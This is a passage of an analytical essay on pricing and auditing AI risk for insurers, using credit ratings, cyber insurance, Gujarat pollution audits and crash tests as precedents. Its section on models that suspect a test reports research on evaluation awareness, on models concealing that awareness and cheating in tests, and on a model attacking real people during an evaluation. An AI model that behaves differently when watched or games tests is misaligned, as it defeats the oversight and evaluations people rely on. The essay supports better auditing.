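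Holding the agencies liable for their mistakes proved harder. They had long argued in court that ratings are opinions with the same constitutional protection as journalism, and in 1999 one judge ruled that an investor had been unreasonable to rely on them, even though regulators relied on them too. The Dodd-Frank Act removed an exemption that had shielded the agencies from liability for ratings in the official documents for new bonds. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in those documents. Some asset-backed bonds couldn't legally go on sale unless the documents included ratings, so the SEC suspended that requirement almost at once. In April 2011, Insurance Journal reported that the SEC had yet to propose most of the other rules the Act required.

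The agencies also remained dependent on issuers. Congress asked the SEC to consider an independent body that would assign an agency to each complex security, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The SEC studied the idea but never set one up. One difficulty is that choosing agencies on merit requires an agreed way to score their accuracy, and agencies might then adapt their methods to the score.

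The SEC now inspects the agencies on its list every year. Its rules bar agencies from rating complex products they helped design, and bar analysts from taking part in fee negotiations. But issuers still pay the agencies, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch still dominate the market. The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* argues that Congress should have abolished the official list so that new analysts could compete on equal terms. State insurance regulators, whom the Act did not bind, still use ratings to set capital requirements for many bonds, although in 2009 they hired an outside firm, PIMCO, to assess insurers' mortgage-backed securities separately.

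Congress also could not easily remove ratings from private contracts. In a 2004 survey cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, 87 percent of responding organisations with debt had at some point been required to maintain a particular rating. Contracts with this requirement often let the lender demand collateral or immediate repayment after a downgrade. In 2008, such terms made the bond insurer MBIA liable for $4.5 billion in collateral and $2.9 billion in termination payments.

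## How cyber insurance grew without a common measure

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, stolen data and computer failures, and it has never had a shared measure of risk like the credit agencies' letter ratings. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s with almost no claims to learn from. By 2025 worldwide premiums had passed $16 billion, according to a Munich Re estimate in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). Insurers can therefore build a large market without agreeing on how to measure the risk. For about two decades they guessed at prices and made money. Then criminals changed tactics, and by 2020 several of the largest insurers were paying out more in claims than they collected in premiums.

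### Guesses, audits and questionnaires

*A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) begins in 1997. The first insurers disagreed about what they were insuring. An executive at Chubb expected claims over what companies published online, while Ty Sagalow of AIG wanted to cover business lost when attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. AIG had no record of such losses, so it treated an attack like a fire. It assumed that customers could prove lost income the same way they would after a fire, then asked technology executives how long attacks would last and how often they would happen. Sagalow later called the result "a complete guess", but AIG reportedly sold about $100 million of the insurance profitably, at a loss ratio of 11 percent.

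Early insurers also relied on audits. Hiscox assessed the security of its customers and their internet providers before it issued a policy. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping customers avoid losses. AIG gave a 25 percent discount to customers with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association. Premiums started at $2,500 a year, according to the book-summary service getAbstract, so the discount saved the smallest customers $625, hardly enough to pay for a security audit. As insurers took on more and smaller customers, they replaced most of the audits with questionnaires.

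American insurers that sell licensed policies must explain their prices to state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) collected 235 of these public filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Few were complete, but they contained 34 different security questionnaires, 56 explanations of how an insurer set its prices and 69 rate schedules, which set out the calculation.

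The explanations show how little the insurers knew. One insurer had received no claims in three years. Another used ten years of loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage other people's money, because those policies had similar limits. Several set their rates by looking at competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues paraphrase as "We're using someone else's guess" in slides also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*.

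A new insurer can reasonably copy an experienced competitor's prices, because it may learn more from them than from three years without a claim. But when many insurers copy, similar prices are poor evidence that any of them is right.

Of the 69 rate schedules, 19 had flat rates. In one example from the slides, the insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.2 percent and the average cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It then set aside 35 percent of the premium for profit and charged $153. This is the same calculation as for the airline's refund agent, except that the insurer used the same probability and cost for every customer.

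The other 50 schedules began with a base rate and adjusted it. A company with assets between $100 million and $250 million might start at $7,000. Raising the limit from $1 million to $5 million multiplies this by 2.987, and a factor of 1.2 for health care brings the premium to about $25,100. One California insurer let its underwriters multiply the price by as little as 0.8 if the customer had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by as much as 1.2 if it did neither. The health care company's premium would then fall between about $20,000 and $30,000. With so few claims, the insurer could not know whether having a security policy and reviewing it every year reduced losses by a third.

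Thirty of the 69 schedules took no account of the customer's security practices. The questionnaires had many questions about how much sensitive data a company held but few about its technology, and only one questionnaire covered security spending. However, the filings don't record the judgements that underwriters made case by case.

For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks. They found that competition discouraged insurers from asking harder questions, because brokers steered customers towards the insurers with the easiest applications. Brokers earned a percentage of the premium, so they had little reason to negotiate a lower price in return for better security. The underwriters gave discounts for a good overall impression of a company's security but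 could not say what any single safeguard was worth.

Cyber insurance grew in this period more because of the law than because of better pricing. By 2007, more than half of American states required companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. Notification was expensive and exposed companies to class actions, so large firms began to buy cover. Even so, Romanosky and colleagues put US premiums at less than $1 billion in 2012, some 15 years after the first policies. The market later grew without a common price. Most AI policies are far newer than cyber policies were in 2012, so their small premium total is weak evidence that the lack of a common price is holding the AI market back.

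### Silent cyber and the NotPetya claims

Other insurers silently covered cyber losses, much as many now do with AI losses. *Silent No More* (Banham, 2019) describes how this "silent cyber" coverage in property policies led to court disputes over damage and lost business after cyberattacks.

In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through company networks in many countries and destroyed data. At least one insurer refused to pay a claim under a property policy, arguing that the attack was an act of war. The policy did not make clear when a cyberattack counts as war, so the dispute went to court. Woods and Moore point out that much of the public criticism fell on cyber insurance, although the policy was not sold as cyber insurance.

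Lloyd's responded by requiring property policies to state by 2020 whether they covered cyber losses, as Leung and colleagues describe it. Insurers mostly excluded these losses and offered separate cyber policies. The order didn't require insurers to agree on the size of the risk, but it moved cyber losses out of policies that covered them at no charge and into policies with a premium for them. It also let insurers see how much cyber risk they had taken on.

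### Ransomware and the price rises

From 2018, ransomware (malicious software that locks a company's files until it pays) replaced data theft as the main cause of claims. Data thieves had mostly attacked large companies with millions of payment card records, but ransomware gangs attacked businesses of every size. The questionnaires had concentrated on how many records a customer held, which is a poor guide to how long the customer could operate without its computers.

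According to figures Woods and Wolff collected from regulators, the median loss ratio among the largest US cyber insurers rose from about 25 percent in 2018 to about 75 percent in 2021. AIG's 2021 ratio was 131 percent. One insurer told researchers it had overhauled its ransomware pricing after 2020, "but candidly, it was from my understanding and not from real data."

The table uses figures for US-based insurers from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators.

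| Year | Premiums | Policies | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 |

The average premium per policy rose 2.7-fold in two years. Some of the increase may reflect larger policies, but most customers were probably paying more for the same cover or less. The US Congress's audit office cites a survey in which more than half of brokers' clients saw prices rise by 10 to 30 percent in late 2020 (GAO, 2021). Insurers also reduced the coverage limits they offered to some sectors, such as health care and education. In 2021 the number of policies fell by about 271,000.

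Insurers could correct their prices this quickly because cyber policies usually last only a year and ransomware victims file their claims soon after an attack. An insurer that sold five-year policies in 2018 would have had to keep its old prices on them through the worst of the losses.

Insurers also began to refuse customers who lacked certain controls. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Some insurers also required software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. An insurer can set such a minimum without knowing whether the control reduces expected losses by 20 percent or 60 percent, because it only has to decide whether to insure companies that lack it.

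An insurer's threat to refuse cover can also influence a customer more than a discount does, because the customer has more to lose. Woods and Moore found that most security controls cost far more than they save in premiums. The same is true of AI audits for companies with small premiums.

Insurers could have required these controls earlier, but any insurer that did so alone would have lost customers to less strict competitors. The payment card industry avoided this problem by writing one security standard that every merchant has to accept. Woods and Moore think a similar agreement among insurers would probably break competition law. Ransomware losses had much the same effect without an agreement, because many insurers became stricter at about the same time. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that the market had rewarded insurers for embracing uncertainty or ignorance until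 ransomware made room for those who could price the risk accurately.

### Scores, guarantees and shared data

An outside-in security rating is the closest thing this market has to a credit rating. A rating company scans the parts of a firm's network that are visible from the internet for weaknesses, such as outdated software, and combines the results into a score. Scanning is cheap enough to use on small customers. Based on NAIC's figures, add-ons to other insurance, which make up 55 percent of US cyber policies, cost about $120 a year on average. No insurer could afford to audit each of those customers, but it can scan them all every month.

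A scan can't show whether a company keeps usable backups or whether its staff would send money to a fraudster. So an insurer needs to know how well the scores predict claims, but much of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Woods and Wolff cite one technology-focused insurer that scanned its customers for weaknesses and warned them about what it found. It reported a 65 percent drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020, a year in which other insurers' ransomware claims rose sharply. But the insurer was reporting on its own product, and the figure reflects the effect of warnings, not the accuracy of a score. Another such insurer found that users of Google Workspace had the fewest incidents, but that might be because those users are smaller or newer companies.

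A better test would be to record every customer's score when the policy begins, then compare the claims of companies that have different scores but are similar in size and business. The results would still be hard to interpret if the insurer acted on the scores, because a company that fixes a weakness after a warning may never file the claim its score predicted.

Some security auditors tried backing their findings with their own money. In 2014 WhiteHat Security promised to refund its fee and pay the first $250,000 of the costs if a customer was hacked. In 2017 another auditor, AsTech, offered up to $5 million, but only for losses from weaknesses that were publicly known at the time of the audit. An auditor that pays for what it misses has a strong reason to look carefully, and an insurer can infer something about the auditor's confidence from the size of its promise. Other security vendors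 soon copied these guarantees, but in practice the guarantees were narrow. One vendor's $1 million guarantee paid at most $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer needed 1,000 infected machines to collect the full amount. At a trade show, a salesperson proudly told one of the researchers that their company had never paid a claim.

A shared claims record took even longer to appear. Woods and Moore found that most insurers were open to sharing data, but that the few with the most data saw their data as a competitive advantage. Major insurers formed CyberAcuView, which pools members' data and gives them the analysis, only in 2021, after the ransomware losses. Trout and colleagues note that exemptions from US antitrust law had already allowed insurers to share loss data. Data are still scarce for the largest events. In 2025 the research organisation RAND proposed that the federal government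 collect incident data itself, as part of a plan to support insurers after a cyber catastrophe (Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*).

Reinsurers may have the widest view of cyber losses. NAIC cites research that found insurers passed 50 to 65 percent of worldwide cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022. Reinsurers usually take a fixed share of both premiums and losses, an arrangement called quota share, and they receive claims data from many insurers. Five reinsurers write about 62 percent of this business and ten write 87 percent. Insurers have no common public measure, but these few reinsurers can compare losses across much of the market and have little reason to publish what they learn.

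Regulators publish premiums, claims and loss ratios, but these figures are easy to misread. Only about a quarter of the US cyber claims that insurers closed in 2024 ended in a payment. For excess policies, which pay only after another policy has run out, fewer than one in 20 did. Customers often notify every insurer that might have to pay, so the number of claims is a poor measure of losses. Loss ratios depend on the price of the insurance as well as the risk.

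### Whether some insurers judge risk better

If careful underwriting works even without a common measure, some insurers should do consistently better than others. The gap between the best and worst insurers in any single year is enormous, but it would be large even if all of them were equally skilled. Suppose 20 equally good insurers have loss ratios that vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The best five in a given year will beat the worst five by about 50 points on average, because they were grouped by their results. A test of underwriting skill therefore has to check whether the same insurers do best year after year.

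NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) and its 2025 successor allow a rough check, since 18 insurance groups appear in the top 20 for both 2023 and 2024. Starr's loss ratio rose from zero in 2023 to 96 percent in 2024, perhaps because claims on new business had not yet arrived in 2023. The table excludes Starr and shows the four best and four worst of the other 17 groups, ranked by 2023 loss ratio.

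| Group | Loss ratio in 2023 | Loss ratio in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AmTrust | 5% | 48% |
| Hartford | 11% | 12% |
| Beazley | 18% | 9% |
| Travelers | 22% | 54% |
| AXA | 63% | 36% |
| Zurich | 64% | 78% |
| Liberty Mutual | 74% | 71% |
| AIG | 79% | 49% |

The gap between the two groups of four fell by half, from about 56 points in 2023 to 28 a year later. Across all 17 insurers, the correlation between their ranks in the two years was about 0.3, or about 0.1 with Starr included. Two years of data can't settle the question, but most of the difference between insurers in 2023 seems to have been temporary.

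Hartford and Beazley are exceptions. Both had loss ratios below the median in every year from 2018 to 2024, according to figures from Woods and Wolff and from NAIC. An insurer would have about a 1 in 128 chance of doing this by luck, so it is unlikely that luck explains two such records among roughly 14 insurers. The two may be better at judging risk, insure safer kinds of business, or charge more. An outsider would need their prices and customer lists to tell which.

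### Did insurance make companies more secure?

Before the worst of the ransomware losses, Woods and Moore concluded that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance". Insurers rarely wrote security requirements into their contracts, and their discounts were too small to change much. They did more after an attack, when they supplied lawyers and technical experts who reduced the cost of the incident. Woods and Wolff similarly judge that, up to 2017, insurers had little influence on security before a breach.

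The spread of minimum controls could have changed this, but the fall in loss ratios in 2022 is weak evidence that it did. Woods and Wolff's table gives premiums and loss ratios for 13 insurers in both 2021 and 2022. Multiplying the two gives a rough total for their claims, which rose slightly, from $2.1 billion to $2.2 billion. Their premiums rose from $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion. Their combined loss ratio fell from about 66 to 53 percent because premiums grew faster than claims. Had premiums stayed at the 2021 level, the ratio would have risen to about 71 percent. Some of the extra premium bought extra cover, so claims per dollar of cover may have fallen, but the published figures don't show by how much.

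Woods and Wolff also mention that the war in Ukraine may have made the year calmer by disrupting the ransomware gangs. Such a disruption would reduce claims whether or not insurers had made anyone safer.

Newer data are mixed. US insurers reported about 7.7 claims per 1,000 policies in 2023 and 10.7 in 2024, but the average ransom paid by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 percent over the same period, which NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. Companies may be suffering more incidents while coping with each one better. This would fit Woods and Moore's finding that insurers help most after an attack, but companies without insurance also bought better backups in these years. Isolating the effect of insurance would require comparing similar companies with and without it, or customers whose insurers introduced a requirement at different times.

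The figures also exclude some of the safest customers. Fred Eslami of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers, says in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that large companies with sophisticated security have for several years been moving their cyber risk to captives, insurers they own. This looks like adverse selection, though big companies have other reasons to form captives. Whatever their reasons, their departure would make the remaining customers look worse as a group even if nobody's security had changed.

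### What guessing cost

Trout and colleagues argue that a lack of coordination has kept cyber insurance well below its potential. They compare worldwide premiums of about $16 billion with total cyber losses "in the tens of trillions", which can't be right as a yearly total. At a loss ratio of about 50 percent, insurers pay roughly $8 billion a year, which is 0.04 percent of $20 trillion, yet Trout and colleagues also report that insurance covers between 1 and 10 percent of all cyber losses. That share implies total losses of $80 billion to $800 billion a year, which fits the estimate of about $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use. The broader point still holds, since even companies with cyber insurance recover only 28 percent of their losses in the average breach.

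Insurers' ignorance hurt customers both before and after the ransomware losses. In the quiet years, customers paid too much, at least by the standards of other insurance. Woods and Wolff cite an Aon report that put the median US cyber loss ratio at 35 percent in 2018, compared with 62 percent for property and casualty insurance in general. After the ransomware losses, customers faced steep price rises, lower limits and sometimes refusal, just when they most wanted cover.

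The cycle may be starting again. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that AM Best counted eight straight quarters of falling US prices up to March 2026, and that the loss ratio rose to 53 percent in 2025. The broker Lockton found that premiums fell 11 percent that year while incidents rose 20 percent, according to Insurance Times. Lockton's head of cyber thinks prices are close to the lowest insurers can sustain. If insurers drop their minimum controls to win customers, that would suggest the controls depended on high prices.

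Yearly contracts may also protect insurers less well than they did in 2021. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) describes a shift towards third-party claims, which are more complex and take longer to settle. If a lawsuit takes three years, an insurer can sell three more rounds of policies at the wrong price before it learns of the mistake. Many AI losses will lead to slow third-party claims like these. A customer who follows an AI agent's bad financial advice might not notice the loss for a year, and a court might need several more to decide who is responsible.

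Cyber insurance is good evidence that AI insurance can grow without a common price for model risk. It also suggests that agreeing on a short list of required safeguards, which is much easier than agreeing on what a missing safeguard costs, would have prevented some of the damage. Trout and colleagues argue that if reinsurers had insisted on minimum controls earlier, insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication before the ransomware surge and softened the price rises that followed. They can't prove this, but it is plausible because multi-factor authentication already existed and insurers were quick to require it once they had lost enough money.

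## Whether a measure stays informative once money depends on it

An insurer that demands multi-factor authentication gives customers a reason to install it, but also a reason to claim falsely that they have. Any score that lowers a premium creates the same temptation. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a statistic tends to stop being a useful guide once people can gain from changing it. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

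### Four ways for a score to go wrong

Even if nobody cheats, luck can make test results misleading. Suppose 100 airlines have identical refund agents that get 0.5 percent of answers wrong, and an insurer gives a discount to any agent with no more than two mistakes in 1,000 test questions. About 12 agents will qualify by chance. Their measured failure rate will average 0.16 percent, but they will still fail 0.5 percent of the time in use, about three times as often. The insurer could correct for this by testing the 12 again and using only the second result.

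A measure can also work over its usual range and fail at the extremes. Among ordinary agents that handle airline refunds, those that give fewer wrong answers are probably better. But an agent that declines to answer almost every question will have the lowest error rate, and its customers may miss the deadline to claim refunds the airline owes them.

A measure can predict good results without causing them. Skilled engineers may both keep detailed logs and build reliable agents, and careful companies may be the ones that seek certificates. If insurers give a discount for logs, other companies will buy logging software, and their agents will fail as often as before.

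Finally, people can game a measure deliberately. An airline could make its agent more cautious during the quarterly retests and relax the agent's instructions afterwards. The auditor would then have tested a different version of the agent from the one customers use. Asking more test questions wouldn't fix that, though it would reduce the role of luck.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has given researchers an unusually good test of deliberate misreporting. Since 1996, many polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in standard units. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.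 Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

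- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

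Near the end of the experiment, the technicians also back-checked plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 percent of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the back-checks were above it. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

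The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants contribute to this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than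 10 percent where the reading was below 1.5 times the limit.

A common unit doesn't by itself make auditors report honestly. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants in the same units, but the regulator considered their reports useless for enforcement. Even if AI auditors all reported wrong answers per 1,000 questions, the airline that hired the most lenient auditor could get the best price.

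Insurers could cheaply copy one of the researchers' checks, which is to look for scores bunched just under the limit. If a standard allowed up to 1 percent wrong answers and most certified agents scored between 0.8 and 1 percent, someone should repeat the tests. The dirtiest plants' response also suggests that prices have an advantage over pass marks, because a premium that rises with every extra failure gives all companies a reason to improve, including those far from the pass mark.

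### How crash ratings recovered

American car insurers have had more success with their own measure, even though manufacturers know the test in advance. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes cars and rates them from poor to good. By 2012 nearly all vehicles earned a good rating in its older frontal test, so the rating no longer distinguished them. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these well-rated vehicles hit only a front corner. IIHS therefore added a harder test, in which only 25 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. At first, about 10 percent of vehicles earned a good rating in this test and 40 percent a poor one.

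By 2016, 13 manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. The institute next ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. In the passenger-side test, the RAV4's structure was pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened.

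Calling this cheating would be a little unfair, because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. In *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*, Toyota similarly said it had acted without waiting to re-engineer both sides. But the choice of test clearly influenced the designs. No organisation other than IIHS ran the newer test. Testers in some other countries run the older frontal test on the right, where drivers there sit, and the RAV4 did well on both sides in that test.

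Two of the SUVs, a Subaru and a Mazda, looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off but held up much worse on the passenger side. An AI auditor who reads a description of an agent's safeguards without testing them could easily miss a similar weakness.

IIHS then began to rate the passenger side too. In the first official group of mid-size cars, 10 of 13 earned good ratings, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested did well on both sides.

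Better driver-side ratings have also remained associated with a lower risk of death in real crashes. In police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, drivers of vehicles with a good rating were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. The risk was 11 percent lower with an acceptable rating and 5 percent lower with a marginal one. IIHS adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, but well-rated vehicles may also be safer for other reasons. The difference is probably larger in the corner crashes that the test imitates, but federal data don't identify those crashes.

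Designing a car for this test isn't a problem if the changes also protect people in real crashes, as a stronger cabin does. The institute could also crash the other side of the car to see whether carmakers had improved only what it measured. AI testers can vary their tests in the same way, but they have no equivalent of the death records to check their scores against.

### Tests that a model has seen before

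An AI model can do well on a test without getting better at the task. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. Suppose the airline's agent gets 0.5 percent of new refund questions wrong, but its underlying model has memorised the answers to 600 of the tester's 1,000 questions. The tester will find about two wrong answers instead of five, and the expected cost of refund claims will appear to be C$16,240 a year instead of C$40,600. This can happen even if nobody at the airline or the developer meant to cheat.

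### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones. They also correctly identified current safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represents those tests as artificial.

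The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published newer findings on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Models also sometimes cheat in tests, and AISI treats its counts of detected attempts as lower bounds.

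A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's automated audit provides somewhat better evidence of an effect. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

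Auditors can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, describes AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Classifiers like those of Nguyen and colleagues could help, but they need access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have.

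A model can behave worse, as well as better, when it suspects a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

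An insurer therefore can't assume that a measured failure rate is too low. The table shows both possibilities for the agent from the earlier premium formula, where one failure in 100,000 interactions meant a premium of $404,000. It assumes that the agent suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and 10 percent of real interactions. In both cases, the agent fails once in 100,000 interactions in its better state and once in 10,000 in its worse state. All these figures except the 96 percent are invented.

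| | Better behaviour when it suspects a test | Worse behaviour when it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in tests | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 10,400 |
| Failure rate in real use | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Premium based on the tests | $549,000 | $3.9 million |
| Premium based on real use | $3.7 million | $767,000 |

In the first case the insurer charges less than a sixth of what it should. In the second it charges five times too much and probably loses the customer.

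The problem is worse when the tester finds no failures. If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, and the tester can learn nothing from those runs about how it behaves at other times, only 1,200 of 30,000 clean tests count. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 400, and the premium at that bound is about $101 million. This is an extreme case. The 96 percent comes from one test of one model, and a model may not suspect a test when it gets an everyday refund question.

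An insurer could correct for a biased test if the bias were stable. If agents always failed seven times as often in real use as in tests, the insurer would learn this from its claims and multiply the test failure rate by seven. But the bias may change with each new model, before the insurer has enough claims to estimate it.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping test questions secret and replacing them regularly makes it harder for models to memorise them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to define their own metrics rather than merely validate methods the company has chosen. But good questions are expensive. At an invented cost of $20 each, 30,000 new questions every quarter would cost $2.4 million a year, about six times the agent's $404,000 premium. Splitting the bill among 100 companies would reduce it to $24,000 each, but the questions would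 then pass through 100 companies' systems and be more likely to leak. Secrecy also makes it harder for a company that fails the test to show that a question was unfair.

New questions don't help if they still look like a test. A tester could instead pose as an ordinary customer on the live system, unannounced like Gujarat's technicians. This would also stop an airline from preparing a special version of its agent for the test. However, the agent might issue real refunds or change real records, so the method is better for finding routine mistakes than dangerous ones.

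Paying auditors from a pool removes their direct reason to please the client, but someone has to make companies contribute, since those that want a lenient auditor won't volunteer. Gujarat's fund also paid almost twice the usual price for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the back-checks, because auditors could have pocketed the money or returned some of it to their clients.

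If someone else assigns the auditor, a company can't dismiss one who reports bad news. But each new auditor has to learn how the client works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing. AI developers may also refuse to open their models to an auditor they didn't choose. Brundage and colleagues propose milder safeguards, including standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Such reforms may be hard to achieve, since in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

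Liability for false reports would give auditors a reason to be careful, but it could be expensive. If an auditor had a 1 percent chance of having to pay for a $10 million loss, its expected cost would be $100,000, enough to double the price of a $100,000 audit. Auditors might also fill their reports with caveats or refuse the riskiest clients, whom insurers most need to know about. Penalties also work only if someone detects the false reports. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certificates, but this did little to stop false reports while nobody repeated their readings. If someone repeats a fifth of all audits at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance of having at least one checked.

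Insurers have a reason to want accurate tests because they pay the claims. If a single insurer paid for better tests, its competitors might benefit too. A jointly funded institute avoids this problem, and Trout and colleagues propose an AI safety research body similar to IIHS. But insurers' incentive covers only the losses they insure, so the airline's insurer would have little reason to test for refund mistakes that cost less than the deductible.

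Back-checks seem the easiest of Gujarat's reforms to copy, because an insurer or a standards body could require them without changing who hires the auditor. If each audit costs $100,000, repeating a fifth of them would add an average of $20,000 per company. At a 25 percent discount, the break-even premium would rise from $400,000 to $480,000. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks of audits, and they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors, so the checkers would need some supervision too.

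Rare AI failures are also harder to check than pollution. If an auditor reports two wrong answers in 1,000 and a second tester finds five, the difference could easily be luck. But if the auditor reports 40 wrong answers across 20 such audits and the second tester finds 100, luck is very unlikely to be the reason. Back-checks of AI audits should therefore judge an auditor on its combined record. An auditor with only a few clients could still misreport for years before anyone had enough evidence to prove it.

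## When every insurer and regulator shares the same error

A second auditor who repeats a test can catch a false report, but not a flaw in the test itself, because both auditors would get the same misleading result. If every insurer prices from that test, no competitor offers a different price that might hint at the flaw. If insurers instead make separate mistakes, customers tend to buy from the one that has underestimated the risk most.

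### Ten insurers and one risk

Suppose ten insurers estimate the expected annual loss from the same AI agent. The true figure is $200,000, and each estimate has a standard error of 20 percent, or $40,000. The errors follow a bell curve, no insurer tends to guess high or low, and all ten add the same percentage charges. The customer buys the cheapest policy.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out when the ten estimates are averaged. The average has a standard error of $40,000 divided by the square root of ten, which is about $12,600, or 6 percent. But the customer takes the lowest quote, not the average. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is typically 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning estimate is about $138,000, or 31 percent too low. An insurer that aimed for a loss ratio of 60 percent would end up with about 87 percent. Economists call this the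 winner's curse. It gets worse with more competition: with 20 insurers, the lowest estimate would be 37 percent too low.

Insurers can correct for this. If each added $62,000 to its estimate, the lowest estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of about 12 percent. But they would need to know how large their errors are and how many competitors they have. Any insurer that skipped the correction would also win most of the business.

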